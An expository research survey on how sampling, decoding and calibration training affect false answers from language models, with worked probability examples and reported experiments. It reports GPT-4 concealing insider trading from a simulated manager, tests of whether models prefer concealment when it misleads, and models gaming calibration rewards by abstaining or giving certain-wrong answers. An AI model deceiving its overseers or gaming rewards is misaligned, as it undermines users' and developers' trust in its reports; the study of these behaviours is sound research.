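Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, introduced the term *selection misattribution* for the mistake of taking a false reply as evidence that the model preferred the falsehood, when the model had given the truth a higher probability and the sampler drew the false answer.

To show that this happens, Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, twenty-line equipment logs and asked yes-or-no questions about them. For example, one log contained seven warnings, and the question was whether it recorded more than five. The answer was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to rely on facts from training. Shkolnikov recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer.

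Many samplers discard improbable tokens before drawing one. On most questions, this removed the false answer. The false answer could still be drawn in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. If that rate held for each model separately, chance could have produced false answers to about 5% of all the questions for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. Some of these false answers may have been the model's most probable answer, because the one-in-five figure isn't limited to cases where the true answer scored higher.

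Shkolnikov then had a random selector, instead of the models, pick "Yes" or "No". It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the true one in most cases. Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought the model was misreporting a log it had been given.

The same problem affects studies of strategic deception. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader and sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.9. GPT-4 used an inside tip and then often hid this from its manager. As Shkolnikov points out, we can't tell from the replies alone whether GPT-4 preferred concealment, and once the sampler had drawn a concealing reply, the rest of the conversation built on it.

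### Tracing one falsehood

A single false reply is compatible with nearly all of these explanations. Repeating and varying the question can rule some of them out.

The simplest check is to ask the same question 100 times in separate conversations, at the settings that users get, and group the replies by meaning. If most replies give the truth and a minority give a falsehood, the falsehood was probably drawn by chance. Chance doesn't explain a falsehood that appears in nearly every reply. If the replies scatter over many answers, the model is guessing. A hundred replies can still miss rare errors, since an answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each reply will be absent from all of them 37% of the time.

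If the model's probabilities are available, a researcher can score the answers directly. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the marker that ends the answer, so that short and long answers can be compared fairly. The researcher should then add the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Shkolnikov also asks questions in both positive and negative forms, because a model may give "Yes" a higher probability whatever the question.

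Answer probabilities are harder to interpret in models that reason before they answer. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before the point where the probabilities were measured. A high probability at that point may therefore only reflect an earlier chance draw. Regenerating the whole reply, including the reasoning, addresses this problem.

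A prompt can test whether the model is imitating someone by attributing the answer to a careful specialist, a joker or a believer in the myth. If the falsehood largely disappears with the specialist, the model can produce the truth and was probably imitating a less careful speaker. The specialist's instructions shouldn't encourage "no comment", though, or the falsehood may disappear only because the model stops answering.

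Finally, a researcher can show the model the competing answers and ask how likely each is to be true. The researcher should do this in a new conversation and attribute the answers to someone else, because instruction-tuned models give higher ratings to answers in their own turn. Asking the model why it gave an answer is much less useful. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and later asked which they had chosen. Their answers were spread across all ten because nothing in the conversation had fixed a choice. The explanations they wrote afterwards matched whichever option the sampler had drawn.

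The model's judgement can also be wrong, and it may be more reliable on some subjects than others. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that existing security benchmarks typically record only whether code is secure, not how confident the model is.

Here is an invented example. A model tells a user that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, when it really lasts for months. Asked 100 times, the model says "months" in 63 replies, "three seconds" in 30 and something else in 7. The researcher scores the common wordings, with these made-up token probabilities:

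- "Three seconds": 0.32 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 30%
- "Several months": 0.36 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 33%
- "Months": 0.31 × 0.97 = 30%

The two true wordings add up to 63%, so the model is about twice as likely to give a true answer as a false one. When the prompt presents the speaker as a fish biologist, "three seconds" falls to 4 replies in 100. In a separate conversation, the model gives that answer a 6% chance of being true. The user therefore got an unlucky draw, and the model had a better estimate than the one it stated.

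Other results would point elsewhere. The table compares this case with three more, all invented:

| Replies that say "three seconds" | Preferred answer | Replies that say it with a specialist as speaker | Model's estimate that it is true | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 100 | Months | 4 of 100 | 6% | Chance draw |
| 88 of 100 | Three seconds | 15 of 100 | 10% | Imitation of a careless speaker |
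| 95 of 100 | Three seconds | 93 of 100 | 90% | Mistaken best estimate |
| 9 of 100, the rest scattered | None stands out | 8 of 100 | 12% | Guess with little information |

None of these checks proves that the model copied the myth from its training data. To prove that, a researcher would have to search the data, which few developers publish. When the data isn't available, the controls from TruthfulQA can help. A model that copied a misconception about goldfish should repeat it when the question is reworded, but not when the question is about an animal with no such myth.

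### Is a sampled falsehood a lie?

Most definitions of lying require more than a false statement. Shkolnikov reserves the word *deceit* for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent to mislead somebody and achieve an objective. Without the requirement of intent, chance alone could produce apparent deceit. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it would say that it will trade and keep quiet about it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the machine chose the concealment at random, not for its effect on anyone. Evans and colleagues similarly define a lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit.

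By these definitions, a falsehood drawn against the model's own ranking isn't a lie. GPT-3's answer about the mirror isn't one either, because GPT-3 preferred it as likely text and gained nothing from the reader's error. A preference that depends on whether the statement can mislead would be evidence of a lie.

Shkolnikov looked for this in a version of the insider-trading scenario. When the prompt said that the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when it said she did. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones. The models were playing a role set by the prompt, and Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that they had a deceptive aim of their own.

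One argument for ignoring intent is that the user ends up with the same false belief whether the model preferred the answer or the sampler drew it. Evans and colleagues would therefore judge AI systems by whether their statements are true, not by whether the systems believe them. Evaluators can apply this standard without settling what a belief is in a machine. It also avoids rewarding a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods, which a test of sincerity alone would do.

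Since no system can be right every time, *Truthful AI* proposes a standard of avoiding *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A chance falsehood is an especially clear case, because the model had already rated the truth higher and the decoder didn't use that information. The model's higher rating for the truth clears it of lying, but also makes the error negligent. The developer who chose the sampling settings is responsible, since the model has no control over which answer is drawn.

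A better argument that sampled replies are dishonest concerns their tone. If the goldfish model states "three seconds" or "months" without qualification, it sounds certain either way, although it gave the true answer a probability of only 63%. Its wording then misrepresents its probabilities in the 63 true replies as well as the 30 false ones.

Intent still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A falsehood drawn by chance should appear at about the same rate whether or not anyone gains from it, so tests in harmless settings give a fair idea of how often it will occur elsewhere. Those tests could miss a strategic falsehood, which would become more common when there is something to gain from misleading people.

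## What changing the decoding method does

The easiest remedy for sampled falsehoods is to keep the model unchanged but stop drawing its answers at random. A developer who wants the most probable answer instead has to decide whether that means the most probable next token at each step, the most probable complete reply, word for word, or the most probable meaning, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word it.

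### Token, string and meaning

Suppose that a model can answer the question about Australia's capital in only five ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "It is Sydney" | 20% |
| "It is Canberra" | 18% |
| "Melbourne" | 25% |
| "Canberra" | 22% |
| "Sydney" | 15% |

Greedy decoding starts with "It" because that is the most common first word, opening 38% of replies. After "It is", Sydney is slightly more probable than Canberra, so the reply is "It is Sydney". The most probable complete reply is "Melbourne", at 25%. But the most probable meaning is Canberra, with 40% across its two wordings, compared with 35% for Sydney and 25% for Melbourne.

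The effect of lowering the temperature also depends on whether the decoder adjusts the probabilities of tokens, strings or meanings. At T = 0.5, for example, it squares those probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

| What the decoder sharpens | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | As T approaches zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (T = 1) | 40% | 35% | 25% | – |
| Tokens | 40.7% | 36.8% | 22.5% | Always Sydney |
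| Strings | 39.3% | 30.4% | 30.4% | Always Melbourne |
| Meanings | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | Always Canberra |

Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that people often confuse sharpening tokens with sharpening strings. Ordinary low-temperature sampling, the token version, adds the probabilities of all replies that begin with a token and then squares the sum. For "It", that gives (0.20 + 0.18)², or 0.144. Sharpening strings squares the probability of each reply before adding, which gives 0.20² + 0.18², or 0.072. "Melbourne" has only one continuation, so it gets 0.0625 either way. Sharpening strings therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable reply over an opening that leads to several moderately probable ones.

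Greedy decoding takes very little computation, but finding the most probable string would require searching an enormous number of replies. *Beam search* approximates this by extending several partial replies at once and keeping the most probable ones. Finding the most probable meaning also requires a rule for deciding which replies count as the same answer.

*Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) shows how much the decoding rule matters. Someone asked over several months what day of the week it is might say "I don't know" 30% of the time and name each of the seven days 10% of the time. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly reproduces it at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to 1. "I don't know" gets a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and each day gets 0.1² = 0.01, so "I don't know" rises to 0.09/0.16, or 56.25%, and each day falls to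 6.25%. Greedy decoding always outputs "I don't know", although the speaker named a day 70% of the time.

If the decoder instead treats the seven days as one group and sharpens the probabilities of the groups, naming a day has a weight of 0.7² and "I don't know" has 0.3², so the probability of "I don't know" falls from 30% to 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. With the same data and temperature, sharpening now makes "I don't know" less likely instead of more likely. Stewart describes a decoder with two temperatures, one for choosing a group of words and one for choosing a word within it, but notes that the training loss doesn't justify any particular grouping.

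The right grouping depends on the purpose. Treating all the days as one group makes sense for studying how often the speaker knew the answer. But for someone who wants to know what day it is, "Monday" and "Tuesday" are different answers. A model without a calendar has a one in seven chance of being right with either, so "I don't know" is the better reply. A decoder that aims at truth should therefore pool only different wordings of the same answer.

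### Majority voting

The practical way to find the most probable meaning is to sample several replies and see which meaning occurs most often. Researchers at Google applied this to reasoning problems in 2022 under the name *self-consistency*. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and a program keeps the most common final answer.

If each reply is true with probability p and there is only one false answer, a vote of five is right when at least three replies are true:

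10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7 the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 84%. At p = 0.3 the same formula gives about 16%.

| Replies in the vote | Truth has 70%, one rival has 30% | Truth has 30%, one rival has 70% | Truth has 30%, every false reply is different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 54.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 89.5% |
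| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that no two false replies agree and that the program breaks ties at random. A true answer with a 30% probability almost always wins a large vote when the false answers are scattered, but almost never when a single myth has the other 70%.

These figures apply to questions where the true answer's share is known. If 70% is instead the model's calibrated confidence in its most probable answer, the gains are much smaller and no vote can be right more than 70% of the time. The same applies to the mental samples in human guessing.

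Voting is useful only if the replies can differ, and at a temperature near zero, eleven replies are usually identical. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that raising the temperature generally makes a model's answers less likely to all share one meaning, but that the extra variety didn't consistently help to detect hallucinations. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for a reply.

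### Greedy decoding on questions about images

Questions about images are a good test of greedy decoding because the answers are usually a word, a number or a letter. In one standard collection, about 89% of answers are a single token, so the most probable token is usually the most probable answer. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when greedy decoding is the best choice and tests it on models that accept images.

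One of the theorem's two conditions follows from a short argument. The chance that the model's top answer is right is at least the model's confidence in it minus the model's calibration error on it. The chance that a sampled answer is right is at most the model's confidence in that answer plus the calibration error. Averaging over questions and subtracting gives

greedy accuracy − sampling accuracy ≥ C₁ − C₂ − E₁ − E₂

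C₁ is the average confidence in the top answer, and C₂ is the average confidence in the answer the sampler draws. E₁ and E₂ are the corresponding calibration errors. If the right-hand side is positive, greedy decoding does better. For a model that splits every question 70/30, C₁ is 70% and C₂ is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%, so greedy decoding is sure to do better if the two calibration errors total less than 12 percentage points. The other condition covers models whose top answers are well calibrated and whose other answers are much worse. If neither condition holds, greedy decoding may still do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

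On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose:

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 83.1% | 79.6% | 76.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.1% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23.5% | 21.9% | 19.7% | 8.8% |

Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the best of six sampling methods on three sets of questions, at three temperatures and with three models. Greedy decoding was more accurate by more than one standard deviation in 24 of the 27 comparisons, even though the test slightly favoured sampling. The researchers had picked each sampling method's settings on the same questions they used to report accuracy. Sampling was more accurate in one comparison, by 35.7% to 34.8%, with LLaVA, the model whose top answers were the worst calibrated.

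The wrong answers from sampling were rarely close to the correct ones. Among 177 chart questions that greedy decoding got right and sampling got wrong, one sampled answer was 26000 instead of 2.6, and another was "Yes" instead of 79. These errors look more like improbable tokens drawn by chance than popular misconceptions.

*Truncation* methods are meant to prevent such draws by discarding improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B at T = 1, top-p sampling raised accuracy on the chart questions from 76.1% to 78.9%, compared with 83.1% for greedy decoding.

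Truncation removes rare errors but leaves common falsehoods at their base rate. If a model assigns 70% probability to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps both, because Canberra alone doesn't reach 90%. Sydney still appears in 30% of replies.

A more probable string isn't necessarily more accurate. Beam search looks for more probable strings than greedy decoding finds, but it scored only 81.0% to 81.4% on the same chart questions with the 3B model.

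Greedy decoding had no clear advantage in a model that reasons before it answers. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B scored 54.1% with greedy decoding and 51.9% to 54.6% with the various sampling methods. Chen and colleagues then sampled the reasoning and used greedy decoding only for the final answer. This scored 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than plain temperature sampling throughout on the three sets of questions. Their best MMMU score, 60.9%, was due more to beam search, which reached 59.8% without the switch to greedy decoding for the final answer. The sampled reasoning has probably settled most of the final answer before the model starts writing it.

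### Why temperature matters little in many text models

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, processed 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answers were known. Some questions asked about people, things or details that weren't in the documents, and a specific answer to one of these counted as a *fabrication*.

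Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It gave the least fabrication in 42 combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did best in the other 48. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would come first in about 22 or 23 combinations. Temperature 0 came first more often than that, so the counts are no reason to expect less fabrication at a higher temperature, though Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models.

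Changing the temperature had small effects. With the shortest documents, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Even at the temperature that minimised its fabrications, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the questions designed to provoke them, so changing the temperature evidently can't remove most of these falsehoods.

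Temperature 0 also made some models repeat a phrase endlessly when given long documents, because greedy decoding cannot leave the loop once repetition is the most probable continuation. With documents totalling 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its replies at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1.

Other recent tests found even smaller effects on accuracy. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked 1,200 questions about Wikipedia excerpts. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 68.8% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and from 91.7% to 91.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the same change moved the rate of complete recall by less than half a percentage point in each of four models. Falcon-7B, an older model, was more sensitive. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity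 of its answers to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset, while the scores of most other models changed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

The likely reason is that post-training has already concentrated these models' answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 800 it gives the true answer 99% probability, and on 150 it gives a false answer 99% and the truth 1%. On the last 50 it splits 70/30 between two answers, and the more probable answer is right on 35 of them. Sampling at T = 1 gets about 823 right (792 + 1.5 + 29), and greedy decoding gets 835. The switch gains only about 12 correct answers, and 165 are still wrong, 150 of them because the model gives the false answer 99% probability.

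An average could also stay the same because corrections and new errors cancel out. Post-training doesn't always concentrate a model's answers enough to make temperature unimportant. The two Qwen2.5-VL models were also post-trained, yet they lost 4 to 7 percentage points when they sampled at T = 1.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports much steeper declines as temperature rises, with small Llama models losing more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But it included only questions that each model had answered correctly before, so added randomness could only lower accuracy. A fair comparison would also include questions the model had got wrong, where a random draw is sometimes correct.

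### Sharpening complete replies

Karan and Du proposed sampling complete replies from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each string to a power α greater than 1. Since nobody can list all possible strings, their method improves a draft step by step. It picks a random position in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the model writes the new text at T = 1, the chance of keeping it is

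min(1, (P_new / P_old)^(α − 1))

P_new and P_old are the model's probabilities for the new and old drafts. The method always keeps the new draft if it is more probable than the old one. If it is half as probable, the method keeps it with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, when α = 4. With enough repetitions, the drafts would follow the power distribution.

On competition mathematics, base models using this method nearly matched models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and they did better on some other tasks, such as writing code. They needed no further training or answer key. The original method was slow, but *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version more than ten times faster, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports one up to 17.6 times faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) save computation by rewriting mainly at the few points where the model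 is uncertain about the next token, because the power distribution differs from the model's own mostly at those points.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these methods don't sample from the power distribution in practice. Two drafts of a long passage can easily differ in probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The formula then keeps the less probable draft 0.7% of the time if α is 1.5, and about once in ten trillion tries if α is 4. Either way, the method almost always moves towards more probable text, so α hardly matters. Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced the gains with a simpler procedure that writes several drafts in parallel and periodically replaces the least probable ones with copies of the most probable.

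They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. Reward training multiplies each reply's starting probability p by exp(reward/β), so a reward of β(α − 1) ln p multiplies it by p^(α − 1), and the product is p^α. The only reward is the model's own confidence, so the training adds no information about truth. These models came much closer to the power distribution, but their gains over ordinary low-temperature sampling were erratic and depended on the model and the task.

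Sharpening the distribution over strings can raise accuracy when correct solutions tend to be more probable than wrong ones, as they apparently are in mathematics and code. The tests didn't cover popular misconceptions. In the example with five replies, sharpening would favour "Melbourne" because all the replies that say Melbourne use the same wording.

### Early slips and lost variety

Each additional token in a reply is another chance for an error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analysed models that copy a string of N bits. If the chance of drawing the wrong bit is at most γ at each step, the chance of at least one error is at most Nγ. Lowering the temperature reduces γ very quickly. If γ is 1% at T = 1, a model copies 100 bits without an error about 37% of the time. At T = 0.5, γ falls to about 0.01% and the success rate rises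 to 99%.

In ordinary text, one slip also makes others more likely. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that *entropy*, the unpredictability of each next token, rose as base models with up to 72 billion parameters generated more text. Human text stays about equally predictable throughout. They suggest that a rare token puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where its predictions become less certain and it therefore samples more rare tokens. On Wikipedia passages and stories, this error accumulated about as fast in large models as in small ones.

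Greedy decoding avoids rare tokens, but it can still commit to a falsehood early. In the example with five replies, choosing "It" ruled out the replies that start with "Canberra", and the decoder couldn't go back. In a vote over complete replies, the model generates each reply from the beginning, so an error in one doesn't affect the others.

Lowering the temperature reduces variety. When Cao and colleagues lowered it from 1 to as little as 0.8, entropy fell but log loss on human text rose, meaning that the models covered less of the range of things people write. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and some of the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. Cao and colleagues proved that adjusting each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it would be can in theory correct the entropy without raising log loss, but they call their procedure impractical.

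A model that always uses the same words is fine for someone asking for the capital of Australia, but much less useful to someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the temperature, but Google and Anthropic no longer let customers change it on several recent models. Those customers can still ask a question several times in separate conversations and keep the most common answer, if they are willing to pay for all the replies.

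## Training models for calibration and honesty

Unlike changing the decoder, further training can change a model's probabilities. It can also change the confidence expressed in its replies. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 30% of its replies, training might lead it to name Canberra every time, or to keep naming Sydney but add that the answer is probably wrong.

### Rewarding right answers

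The usual right-or-wrong reward favours the most likely answer but does not depend on how confidently the model states it. "Canberra", "probably Canberra" and "Canberra, with complete certainty" all score 1, while "Sydney, with complete certainty" and "I don't know" both score 0.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen 2.5 3B on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The model stated a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. After training, its average stated confidence had risen from 95% to 99%, but it was right 67% of the time. On the hardest problems, it was right 32% of the time and its stated confidence still averaged 99%.

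The same reward discouraged abstention. In a second experiment, Qwen3 4B answered questions from a set of documents, some of which were missing. It declined 27% of the hard questions before training and 6% afterwards. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 11% to 21%, so some of the new attempts may have been correct, but the other 79% of its replies were wrong or abstentions.

A reward based on human preferences can encourage unwarranted confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that reward models, which stand in for human graders during training, often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct.

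### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misstated confidence. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

The second part is the Brier score for a single outcome. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.) A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

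If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence, q, equals the real chance of being right, p. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The best policy is therefore to give that answer and state p as the confidence.

Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 30% chance. Giving the more probable answer with 70% confidence yields an average reward of 0.49, while giving it with 100% confidence yields 0.40. Giving the alternative with 30% confidence yields 0.09. A model that samples between the two answers 70/30, stating the correct confidence each time, averages 0.37. This reward therefore discourages both overstating confidence and sampling answers in proportion to their probability.

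Pretraining also uses a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of the next piece of text, whereas the rule here scores predictions of whether an answer is right. If answers backed by 70% of documents are right 95% of the time, a model can learn to state 95% confidence in them.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset supplies along with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the models on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

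| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term hardly changed the model's accuracy but almost eliminated its calibration error. On the other datasets, the calibration error was less than half that of correctness training, but it was still 0.21, which means the model's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

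A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence isn't useful. A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would have an error of zero, but its confidence would never help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. A better check is to pick one right and one wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. After correctness training, the right answer came out ahead 50% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. With the Brier term, the figure was 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other sets, so the stated confidence carried some information, though it would still mislead a user in about three of ten such comparisons.

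Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty improved calibration much less than rewarding honest confidence did. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-trained model the longer prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis, and omitting it shortened the model's replies from 249 tokens to 113.

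Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% with training for correctness alone, and calibration error was 0.10 against 0.26. In one variant, first training the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis reduced its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model output its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

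Stated confidence can also change which answer a user receives. Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving Sydney three times at 20% confidence and Canberra twice at 90%. Sydney wins an ordinary vote, but Canberra wins by 1.8 to 0.6 if each answer is weighted by its confidence. Averaged over the seven question sets, the weighted vote was more accurate than the ordinary one.

For the weighted vote to work, the model must be able to assign low confidence to an answer it has just given. On HotpotQA, the Brier-trained model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 100%, as they should. On unfamiliar tasks they often added up to more, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Instruction-tuned models also tend to favour answers that appear in their own turn, which could have the same effect. A model that samples the wrong answer "Sydney"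 by chance may then state too much confidence in it.

### When a wrong answer scores best

Although accuracy barely changes, rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with 70% confidence gets an expected Brier reward of −0.21, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence gets 0.

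Adding the correctness reward removes this incentive only if the penalty for misstated confidence is small enough. The next table gives the expected reward for an answer with honestly stated confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log loss | Brier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
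| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first reward column, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. With a doubled Brier penalty, an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less than one that is certain to be wrong. With log loss, that threshold is about 65%.

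Tan and colleagues trained models with each of these rewards. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 3B, on BigMath and on a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen paragraphs removed from each question.

| Reward | Accuracy, BigMath | Calibration error, BigMath | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 67.4% | 0.32 | 42.0% | 0.55 |
| Correctness and Brier | 66.8% | 0.02 | 41.7% | 0.06 |
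| Correctness and twice Brier | 67.1% | 0.04 | 28.6% | 0.04 |
| Correctness and log loss | 63.4% | 0.08 | 9.5% | 0.02 |
| Brier alone | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.005 |
| Log loss alone | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.005 |

The models with the lowest calibration errors on BigMath were useless because they had stopped trying to answer. On HotpotQA, training with the doubled Brier penalty produced lower accuracy than correctness training, and the drop was larger on hard questions (from 21% to 10%) than on easy ones (from 63% to 53%). On one question, the model gave phrases such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence in six of eight replies and guessed "Hog" in the other two, with 60% and 70% confidence.

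Answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence isn't dishonest, and many users would prefer it to a guess. It counts as an error here because the answer key doesn't include abstentions. In effect, the doubled penalty trains the model to abstain below 50% confidence. That is a problem for developers who want an attempt at every question, but others may want something close to this behaviour.

The single Brier penalty also weakens the incentive to guess, though it never makes abstaining better than guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05 under the correctness reward alone and 0.0025 with the Brier term added. That may be why Qwen3 4B still declined to answer 25% of hard HotpotQA questions after training with the combined reward, compared with 6% after correctness training. But the share that Gemma 4 E2B declined fell from 42% to 3% under the combined reward.

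The models didn't always exploit a flawed reward. On DeepMath-103K, a harder set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B stopped answering when Tan and colleagues used a reward that combined correctness with log loss. Qwen3 4B reached 78.7% accuracy with the same reward, its highest on that set under any reward they tested. If most of its answers were likely enough to be right, declining to answer would have done little to increase its reward.

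Another result on DeepMath-103K makes the combined reward look better than it probably is. Qwen3 4B was right 70.5% of the time after training with correctness and Brier, and only 45.3% after training with correctness alone. But more than half of the correctness-trained model's replies were in an invalid format, perhaps because they were cut off for length. On BigMath, where formatting was rarely a problem, adding the Brier term did not improve accuracy.

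A model that is well calibrated over a whole test can still be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on BigMath for correctness and Brier score, had an overall calibration error of 0.02. Its average stated confidence was 86% on easy problems, where it was right 95% of the time, and 50% on hard problems, where it was right 31% of the time.

In a few training runs, the model repeatedly stated a confidence of 10 out of 100 while its written analysis expressed high confidence, apparently because it had misread the scale as 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when Tan and colleagues repeated the runs.

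### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure by scoring abstentions higher than wrong answers. Two methods from 2025, TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. As on an exam that penalizes wrong answers, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL sets λ to 1, so the threshold is 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ.

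A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of caution, but the same model may have to answer both pub quiz questions and questions about drug doses. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow a target t given in the prompt. At t = 0.9, the model should abstain often enough that at least 90% of the answers it gives are right. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), as in the open rubrics Kalai and colleagues proposed.

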